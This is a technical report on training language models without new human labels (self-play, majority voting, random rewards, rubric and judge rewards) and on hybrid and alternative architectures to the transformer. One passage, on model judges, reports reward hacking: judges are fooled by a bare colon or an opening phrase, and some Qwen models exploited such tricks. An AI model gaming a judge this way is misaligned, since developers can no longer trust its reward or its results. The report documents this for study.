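The reward for proposing a problem is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, except that a problem the model always or never solves earns nothing. A problem it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125. This pushes the model to keep writing problems near the limit of its ability. The team provided only one example, a program that returns its input, and says that even this was unnecessary.

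Zhao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 specialised in code. They raised its average score on three programming tests from 56.6 to 61.6 percent, and its average on six mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, although they had trained it only on code. Its combined average of 50.4 percent was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Several models trained on human-written problems still scored higher in mathematics, and one reached 45.8 percent.

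The gains grew with the size of the starting model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model from Meta that was weak in both subjects, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written mathematics problems. "Zero data" means that people supplied no new problems or answers after pre-training. People had still written the text from which the starting models learned to program, and Zhao's team chose the types of problem. Running the code in Python also gives a perfect check on the answers, which few other subjects have.

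### Voting on the answer

A model can also train on questions that have no known answers by using its own most common answer as the label. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called this test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the questions of the test it is about to take, without seeing the solutions. It answers each question 64 times to produce the label, then trains on 32 of those attempts. Each gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the label and 0 if it does not.

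| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0% | 55.8 → 83.2% | 33.2 → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0% | 40.8 → 51.0% | – |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test also improved its scores on the others, so the model did more than settle on answers to particular questions. Zuo and colleagues also found that a trained model could do better than the starting model's majority vote, because the votes improved during training.

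Voting helps only when the right answer tends to win. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five independent attempts is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model takes the majority vote of five attempts as its label. If each attempt has a 60 percent chance of being right, the vote is right 68 percent of the time. If the chance is 40 percent, the vote is right only 32 percent of the time. With 64 attempts, the vote is right about 95 percent of the time in the first case and 5 percent in the second, so adding votes makes a wrong label more likely when each attempt is usually wrong. When a question has many possible answers, a right answer with 30 percent of the votes can still win if the wrong answers are scattered. But *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for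 Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on hard problems a model often repeats the same mistake, which leaves the right answer in the minority.

Training makes this worse over time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what would happen if a model adapted fully to one round of voting. If the winning answer had probability p before the round, its new probability p′ would satisfy

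p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p),

where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its previous version. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 percent reaches 64 percent after one round, 83 after two and 93 after three. Real updates go only part of the way, but they move in the same direction. Whether the answer is correct does not appear in the formula.

He et al. then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, voting worked as well as using the true answers. Later, the model's answers matched its own votes more and more often while its accuracy fell. Four other rewards based on the model's own confidence also eventually failed, some by making the model repeat itself or give very short answers. Adjusting the training settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

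Training on small sets of 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. This may help explain the good results in *TTRL*, since the AIME has only 30 questions a year. Voting could still help adapt a model to a small, specialised set of questions, but so far it does not look like a way to keep improving a general model.

An outside check could correct a popular wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes verifying answers with software tools before counting them in the vote. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model checked its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Checking such a solution is much easier than finding one. The model had already been trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from over 60 to over 80 percent and did not collapse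 as it had with voting.

### Why a random reward can work

In one experiment, He's team chose 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained the model on those wrong answers. Its scores on other tests still improved. If wrong labels can improve a model, better scores are not enough to show that the model learned anything from the labels.

Rulin Shao and colleagues had made the same point more dramatically in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2, an open model from another developer, improved little or got worse. Most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a test newer than the model.

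Shao's team attributed the effect of random rewards to the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional, so if it is 20 percent, a token at 50 percent can rise to 60 percent, while one at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning by writing code, which helps it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that random rewards carry no useful information under such a limit and mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

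Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to recall memorized answers instead of reasoning. Others argue that the proportional limit is too weak to explain the gains, and they also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

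*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) suggests that this is not peculiar to Qwen. It trained a version of OLMo-2 on "questions" made of random tokens and rewarded the answers by coin toss. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the random tokens, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 percent. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A model can't learn mathematics from random tokens, so it must already have been able to do much more than its first score suggested.

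Studies of training without labels therefore need a comparison with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 36.7 points on MATH-500 in *TTRL*, but some of that gain might have appeared with random rewards. *TTRL* and Shao's experiments differed too much to estimate that share by subtracting one gain from the other. Llama's 15.1-point gain is better evidence for voting, because random rewards did little for Llama on mathematics in Shao's experiments. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that random rewards helped Llama on only two of the kinds of task it tested.

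Some apparent gains may also come from models learning to format their answers. A grading program marks a correct answer wrong if the program can't find it in the response. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the improvement on unfamiliar subjects comes from formatting.

### New abilities or better odds

If random rewards can bring out hidden ability, correct rewards may be doing largely the same thing. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem is

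pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt, its pass@1 is 5 percent and its pass@128 is over 99 percent. If training raises that chance to 80 percent on 70 percent of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises to 56 percent and pass@128 falls to 70 percent. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

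Yue's team found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but their starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters beat its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers also read the starting model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems from another test. For 24 of them, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses did not explain the results. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did increase the range of problems it could solve.

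The published comparisons mostly involved models of 7 to 32 billion parameters after fairly short training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training on more varied tasks can produce solutions that the starting model never finds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the same for training that presents problems in a planned order. Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested longer training, better exploration and tasks with many steps as ways to overcome the limit.

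Other results support their original finding. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on a scheduling problem and a number-sequence problem, each with a unique best solution. Scores improved, but often because the models relied more on superficial shortcuts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked inside trained models and concluded that training changes which answers they give but leaves their internal signs of arithmetic errors much the same.

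The distinction matters less in practice because errors compound over a long task, so better reliability on steps the model could already manage can make a new kind of task feasible. For example, raising a model's success rate on each step of a 50-step task from 90 to 99 percent raises its chance of completing the task from about 0.5 percent to 60 percent.

The distinction matters more for how much human data models need. If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities reliable, developers can use fewer labels, but the abilities still have to come from pre-training or from a stronger model. The strong FrontierMath results of 2026 do not settle whether this is the case, because developers were improving pre-training and reinforcement learning at the same time. To separate the two effects, an outsider would need the base models from before reinforcement learning.

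### Work that no program can check

Most tasks have no answer key. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reinforcement learning needs hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, and names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. One option is to divide the judgement into smaller ones, as doctors did when they wrote HealthBench's rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had a language model write the rubrics using reference answers. Training on these rubrics raised HealthBench scores by up to about 30 percent compared with training on a judge's overall rating. This took far less work from experts, but it still needed reference answers and a model to apply the criteria.

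Models that judge answers make mistakes. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Yet when they swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65 percent of cases. Two weaker judges preferred an answer padded with repeated points 91 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4. Newer judges are better but can still be fooled. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that judges given the correct solution sometimes accepted a bare colon, or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", as a correct answer.

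The pattern of a judge's errors matters more than their number. If a judge accepts 90 percent of good answers and 5 percent of bad ones at random, good answers still earn more on average, so training moves in the right direction, but with more noise. A judge that accepts the same trick every time does more harm, as in Karpathy's example of gibberish that earned full marks. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can exploit a trick only if it is capable of producing it. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B did not cheat even when researchers had prepared it to, while Qwen models of similar size did. A judge that works for today's model may therefore fail with its successor, and someone has to look for the new failures.

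Mathematical proofs are an encouraging intermediate case, because they are either valid or not, but ordinary software can't check one written in normal prose. DeepSeek had left such proofs out of R1's training, but returned to them in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2. Experts first graded a set of proofs, and DeepSeek used the grades to train a model to find errors. A second check tested whether the reported errors were real. The process needed expert grading to start, but repeated automatic checks replaced the human grades entirely for the last two rounds of training. The resulting model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

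### When the student is better than the teacher

Human labels become less useful as models overtake the people who write them. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model to label examples and trained a much larger one on those labels, errors included. They measured the result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

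PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 80, and the same student would have scored 90 with correct labels, the PGR is 20/30, or 67 percent. A PGR of zero would mean that the student did no better than its teacher.

With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, GPT-4 recovered about a quarter of the gap on standard language tasks. Burns's team then changed the training so that GPT-4 could keep its own answer when it was confident that the teacher was wrong, and it recovered nearly 80 percent. Ordinary training did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like judging open-ended work, recovering only about 10 percent of the gap.

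In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models without human labels. Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together, so that a model can predict each label from the others. On three tasks, including judging which answers are more helpful, training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones and better than training on labels from crowdworkers. The team also trained a reward model for a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku without human labels, and both the reward model and the resulting assistant beat versions based on human labels.

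This is the best evidence so far that a model can supply its own judgements outside mathematics and code. The method works by bringing out an idea of helpfulness that the model had already formed from human text. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference, for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance. A model can't discover by itself what a particular customer wants, or what people will come to value after its text was collected, so a developer would still have to ask them.

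### A test with no new human grading

In mathematics and programming, developers can already train models for thousands of steps without human ratings. For open-ended work, public demonstrations have been limited to short training runs, single rounds of self-labelling, or AI judges that people repeatedly fix.

One experiment could largely settle how far models can train without new human labels. A laboratory would freeze all human input on a certain date, including rubrics, reference answers and corrections to the judge, then keep training the model on open-ended work such as legal memos, research plans or product designs. For comparison, it would train two other copies from the same starting point with the same computing power, one with new human grading and one with random rewards. At intervals, experts would compare answers to new tasks without knowing which version wrote them. The laboratory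 would use their verdicts only to measure progress, never for training.

With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a model that won 55 percent against its earlier self would probably have improved. One such result would not be enough, since the voting experiments also began well. The model would have to keep beating its earlier versions well past the 1,000 steps at which He's most stable run collapsed, and stay ahead of the copy with random rewards. The result would also have to hold for more than one family of models. If the model also kept pace with the copy that received new human grades, developers would have good reason to stop paying for those grades.

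## Whether another architecture is displacing the transformer

Researchers have reduced the amount of text and labels that transformers need, mainly by changing how they train them. They also have a reason to change the transformer itself, because attention requires a lot of computation when a text is long. Other designs avoid most of that computation, and by 2026 several large models used them in most of their layers. The largest of these models all still use some attention.

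### What attention costs

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term and the keys like entries in an index. The layer compares the newest token's query q with the key k of every token so far, then takes a weighted average of their values v:

output = Σ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = e^(q·kⱼ) / Σₘ e^(q·kₘ).

The product q·kⱼ is large when the query matches token j's key. If one token's key matches much more strongly than the rest, the layer retrieves that token's value almost unchanged, even from thousands of tokens back.

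Attention makes about n²/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens. That is 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so 100 times the text needs 10,000 times the comparisons. The rest of the network's computation grows only in proportion to the text's length, so attention dominates the total only when texts are long. The model must also keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while it generates text. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model can need 512 mebibytes (MiB, slightly over a million bytes each) for them, or 128 MiB in a common version that uses less memory.

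A state-space model instead reads the tokens in order and updates a memory h of fixed size:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here x is the current token's representation and y is the layer's output. A sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, B sets what it writes to memory, and C sets what it reads out. In Mamba, the best-known design of this kind, the layer computes B and C from the current token, along with a gate that controls both forgetting and writing. A high gate value replaces nearly all of the memory with the new token, while a low one leaves the memory almost unchanged. Each token takes the same amount of computation, so 100 times as much text needs only 100 times as much computation.

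Gated DeltaNet, a related design, writes to its memory more selectively. For each new token, it looks up the value already stored under that token's key and writes only the difference between that value and the new one. One such layer needs about 1 MiB of memory, regardless of the text's length.

### What a fixed memory loses

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit for every model with a fixed memory, however it updates that memory. A memory of M bits has 2^M possible states, but a vocabulary of D tokens allows D^L different texts of L tokens. If all those texts are equally likely, the chance that the model can repeat one exactly is at most

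2^M / D^L.

A memory of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the memory can hold roughly 2,000 of them. Ordinary prose takes less room because it is more predictable, but phone numbers and passwords can't be compressed this way.

Trained models fall short well before this limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, and transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory models. They also tested existing models on looking up a number in a phone book included in the prompt. Pythia, a family of transformers, clearly beat Mamba models of similar size even though Mamba had the lower loss on ordinary text, so a low average loss doesn't rule out a serious weakness.

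*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024) repeated the comparison at a more realistic size, about 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on the same data with the same settings, so each used a similar amount of compute. The transformer found phone numbers almost perfectly in lists of up to 4,096 tokens, the length it had trained on. Mamba and its successor, Mamba-2, began to fail at about 500 tokens. They often got several digits right and in the right place, so they had retained the entries, but imprecisely.

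On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Mamba-2 scored 29 percent and the transformer scored 46 percent after training on 1.1 trillion tokens. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 49 percent and the transformer 50 percent. The early gap came mostly from the multiple-choice format. When the researchers removed the lettered options and scored the text of each answer, the models did about equally well after the shorter training. The phone-book weakness did not go away with more training.

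A small memory doesn't explain all of this. If the prompt names the person before the phone book begins, the model needs to store only one number, yet Mamba still does much worse than a transformer. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, traced the cause in two Mamba-2 models. The gates control what the model writes to memory as each token arrives, but the network needs about ten layers to identify the requested entry, and the gates reflect this only several layers later. By then, the number has already gone through the layers that should have stored it. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled accuracy on long phone books in one model. Raising the gates for just the number's ten digits made it nearly perfect.

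Better designs or training may fix the late gates, but they can't help when the question comes at the end of a long text, because the model then has to store everything somebody might ask about.

### Mixing the two

Waleffe's team also built a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, four attention layers and 28 layers that process each token separately. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, averaging 55.8 percent against 53.2. A version adapted to long texts found every number in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens, though hybrids had trouble with three tests that required combining several documents. The team predicted that the hybrid would generate text up to eight times faster after a long prompt, which is consistent with its having four attention layers to the transformer's 32.

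*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, provides the closest recent comparison. It modifies an existing transformer, Olmo 3, in which three-quarters of the attention layers looked back only 4,096 tokens. The hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet and keeps full attention in every fourth layer. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, were trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, and processed text at nearly the same speed. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35 percent fewer training tokens and its MMLU score with 49 percent fewer.

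| Test, after the last stage of base training | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Multiple choice, science subjects | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| LBPP, programming problems kept aside during development | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| RULER, finding and combining facts in 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 85.0 |

Part of the RULER gain comes from a newer way of adapting the model to long texts. The hybrid scored 76.9 with Olmo 3's method. The two models' later training also differed slightly in data and settings. The saving in pre-training text is a cleaner result, and it shows that changing the architecture can reduce the need for data. Needing 35 percent less text is like having about 1.5 times as much. That is less than the fivefold saving Kim and colleagues estimated for ensembles with strong weight decay, but it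 takes almost no extra compute.

Merrill and colleagues also proved that a hybrid can in principle solve some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. In practice, the hybrid's results on code were mixed, and right after pre-training it scored 2.5 points lower than Olmo 3.

### Hybrids in large models

AI21 Labs' Jamba, released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. In Nvidia's Nemotron-H models from 2025, about one in seven of the layers that pass information between tokens uses attention. Alibaba adopted Gated DeltaNet for Qwen3-Next in 2025, and its Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, according to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026).

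The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, refined Gated DeltaNet into Kimi Delta Attention. Gated DeltaNet fades everything in one part of the memory at the same rate, while Kimi Delta Attention fades each row at its own rate. The company's report *Kimi Linear* claims that the resulting hybrid is the first to beat full attention in fair comparisons across short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Nvidia's hybrid had already beaten a transformer on short texts in 2024, so the novelty is the range of tests. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a later report from another developer, says that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

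Moonshot then used these layers in Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) announced as the first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 use attention. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* (codepointer) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 fourth of 580 models, with 57.1 points against 59.9 for the leader, Claude Fable 5. A model with attention in only about a quarter of its layers can therefore score close to the best.

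The ranking doesn't show how much the architecture contributed. Moonshot says that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this figure also includes better data, better training methods and a design that uses a smaller share of the parameters for each token. K3 is also very large, so a fair test would compare it with a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, and nobody has published that comparison.

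### Replacement or absorption?

Attention layers are now the minority in K3 and Qwen3.5, but they still do a job that the other layers do badly, which is looking up information from earlier in the text. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers had a hybrid read a passage, reset one of its two kinds of memory, and had it answer a question with the other. They concluded that the fixed-size memory does not work as a store in which the model can look things up. The recurrent layers, which update this fixed-size memory, need less computation than attention layers and also assist them. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that they help to build the query with which the attention layers search.

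*Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) calls the different mechanisms "often complementary rather than mutually exclusive". Developers can combine them without starting again, since *Priming* (2026) presents a way to turn trained transformers into hybrids. Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning stay the same. So far the transformer is absorbing these mechanisms, which in Genewein and colleagues' terms is an evolution of the current paradigm.

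A hybrid model with attention in a quarter of its layers makes a quarter as many comparisons between tokens as one with attention in every layer, but doubling the text still quadruples that number. Developers are therefore also changing the remaining attention layers. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, replaces K3's 24 attention layers with sparse attention, which applies full attention only to selected tokens. DeepSeek developed this method, and *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4.1 reduces computation further by reusing selections across layers. But a small scoring step still compares every token with every earlier one before the selection, so some of the computation remains quadratic.

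All these designs are public because the developers released the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish layer-by-layer designs of their leading systems. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described the model as a transformer but withheld its size and other details. Outsiders can't tell from a million-token input limit whether a closed model uses full attention, sparse attention or a hybrid, since all three could support it. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) limits its model comparison to eleven open-weight systems. This secrecy could complicate the wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush over whether transformer-like models will still lead in 2027. A closed laboratory could already have replaced attention in most of its model's layers, or tried that and gone back.

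### Filling in many words at once

Diffusion language models learn to restore texts in which a random share of the words has been hidden. To write, they start with a fully hidden or scrambled passage and improve it over several rounds, working on many positions in parallel, while an ordinary, or autoregressive, model needs one round for every token. Most diffusion language models are still transformers, so their success would replace left-to-right prediction but not the architecture.

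Diffusion models' claimed advantage with scarce data matters more for how much text future models need. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), by Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compared diffusion models with ordinary autoregressive models as both trained repeatedly on the same text. The autoregressive models were better at first, around the amount of compute that the Chinchilla rule recommends, but with more passes they stopped improving and began to overfit. The diffusion models kept improving, overtook them and showed no overfitting.

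A likely reason is that a diffusion model trains on a different pattern of hidden tokens in each pass over the data. A text of 1,000 tokens has 2^1000 possible patterns, while an ordinary model makes the same 1,000 predictions every time. But the diffusion model needs more compute. If training hides half the tokens on average, each pass trains the model on only half as many predictions, and many of them are harder because more of the context is missing. The advantage therefore appears only when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. The experiments also used well under a billion unique tokens, a tiny fraction of what a leading model trains on.

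Later work suggests that ordinary models can gain the same benefit. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to the random hiding of words, and finds that ordinary models trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay learn at least as much from the same data. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' comparison. The benefit from repeated data is therefore a weak reason to expect diffusion models to replace ordinary models. Speed is a better reason, especially for companies that serve many users.

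### Puzzles, start-ups and their claims

Some very small models do surprisingly well on puzzles by running the same few layers many times. These recursive models keep a draft answer and an internal state, and repeatedly pass both through the network to improve the draft. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the start-up Sapient Intelligence published in 2025, has 27 million parameters. A few months later, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung reported 45 percent on Chollet's first ARC test, ARC-AGI-1, with a model of only 7 million parameters.

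The ARC Prize Foundation confirmed that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 32 percent on hidden puzzles, which is remarkable for a model of its size. It also found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well in its place. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered more than the special architecture, and most of the score came from training on the example grids of the test puzzles. A model trained this way can't do general tasks such as writing an email or translating a sentence.

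In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of the Palo Alto start-up Pathway, about building models that reason in internal numbers instead of words and learn from experience. Pathway's latest published model, BDH-CQ, has 150 million parameters. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that it solved almost 30 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with two attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better on its low setting but cost about 11 times as much to run. These figures come from Pathway's own preprint, and many larger models score far higher.

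Other companies make broader claims, most of which MIT Technology Review's *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs* (2026) describes:

| Company | What it changes | What the company claims | Scope of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | A state-space memory replaces attention | Its model solved over 97 percent of 250,000 hard sudokus, while several leading models solved none | One kind of puzzle |
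| Subquadratic | Attention covers only selected pairs of tokens | Its model rivals leading ones on a handful of tasks | Mainly search and coding |
| Manifest AI | A rolling summary replaces attention | Its Brumby model rivals some versions of Qwen | General language, against selected rivals |
| Liquid AI | Its own layers make up 80 percent of a hybrid | Its models match rivals four times their size | General language, on small devices |
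| Inception | Diffusion replaces word-by-word writing | Mercury 2 matches some GPT-4 models from 2023 and is ten times faster | General language, three years behind |

The sudoku result is less impressive than it sounds, because short conventional programs also solve sudokus, and Stamirowska concedes that a language model could write one. The result shows that reasoning in words works badly for some puzzles, but not whether Pathway's design would help with medicine or law.

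Subquadratic's claim would matter most if outsiders confirmed it. In the company's measurements, reported by SoylentNews (2026), its method ran 7.2 times faster than full attention at 128,000 tokens and 52.2 times faster at a million. The input is about eight times longer in the second case and the speed advantage about seven times larger, roughly what one would expect if the method's work grows in proportion to length. However, speed alone is easy to achieve by ignoring most of the text. The company says its model also scored 83 on a test of finding items in long texts, against 74 for GPT-5.5. It isn't releasing the model's parameters, which makes independent checking harder. Manifest AI and Liquid AI have released models, and Liquid AI reports almost 34 million downloads.

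A new architecture's success in a narrow field can also be mistaken for displacement, even when it doesn't compete with the transformer. 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report on Accelerated Understanding, which says its model can take in 5 trillion units of data at once, about 5 million times as much as leading language models. The model predicts physical processes such as heat flow and isn't mainly meant to understand or write text.

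### What a new architecture is worth

Before the transformer, the leading language models were recurrent networks, especially long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared LSTMs with transformers by training both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2017, the ratio was about 77. At 2023 levels, moving from LSTMs to early transformers would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

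The advantage grows because the two loss curves have different slopes. Suppose the loss above its floor falls as A₁C^(−p) for the old architecture and as A₂C^(−q) for the new one, where C is training compute. If the new architecture needs only C/f to match the old one, then

f = (A₁/A₂)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q).

When p and q are equal, the second factor is 1 and the new design saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If p is 0.2 less than q, the saving quadruples with each thousandfold increase in compute (1,000^0.2 ≈ 4). The post-2017 transformer improvements that Gundlach's team tested hardly affected the slope, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

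The factor of 352 is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figure is a very long extrapolation, and a small error in either slope would change it a lot. The comparison also used the LSTM, a design available in 2012, so the result is not direct evidence about Mamba or Gated DeltaNet, which came much later.

At 7 billion parameters, Olmo Hybrid's saving was 1.5-fold measured by loss and twofold measured by MMLU score, far below the transformer's advantage over LSTMs even in 2017. Merrill and colleagues report that hybrids also scale better than transformers in smaller controlled experiments, so their advantage might grow. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as betting that researchers can still find an architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". No published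 rival to the transformer has shown an advantage that large in general language.

### Losing for reasons other than merit

A better architecture could still fail to replace the transformer. One reason is what the researcher Sara Hooker called the "hardware lottery" in 2020: ideas succeed partly because they suit the available chips and software. AI chips are fastest at multiplying large tables of numbers. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text together that way, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time.

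Gundlach and colleagues compared operations instead of hours, so this handicap doesn't explain the LSTM's poor results. Newer recurrent designs largely avoid it, because their simpler updates let chips process many tokens in parallel. At 8 billion parameters, Mamba-2, a redesign of Mamba that fits the chips better, trained almost three times as fast as the original. The Nvidia hybrid used 29.9 percent of its chips' theoretical speed and the transformer used 30.7 percent, so chips now give the transformer little advantage over such hybrids. A design that can't use large multiplications would still have the handicap.

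New layers also need new software. Before it released K3, Moonshot was still working with companies that run models and with volunteer programmers to make the new design work reliably. Large developers can afford this work, but a small one may lose customers before the software is ready.

Researchers have also tuned transformers far more than other architectures. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Researchers took years to find good settings for transformers, and a new design trained with those settings may look worse than it is.

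Small experiments can also make a new design look worse than it is, as happened with vision transformers. Nvidia's hybrid trailed the transformer on MMLU until both had been trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens, then took a clear lead, so a comparison that stopped at 1 trillion would have been misleading. By the usual formula, training one 8-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, which is more computing than most universities can pay for. University groups have the most freedom to try unusual designs, but most of them can't test those designs properly.

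### What would count as displacement

The clearest sign that another architecture is displacing the transformer would be a general-purpose model with no attention layers, full or sparse, that matches the best transformers and hybrids on independent tests, including exact recall from long texts. Its developer would also have to show that the result doesn't come from more compute or better data. Another hybrid near the top of the rankings would not be enough, because it would still use attention to look up details from earlier in the text.

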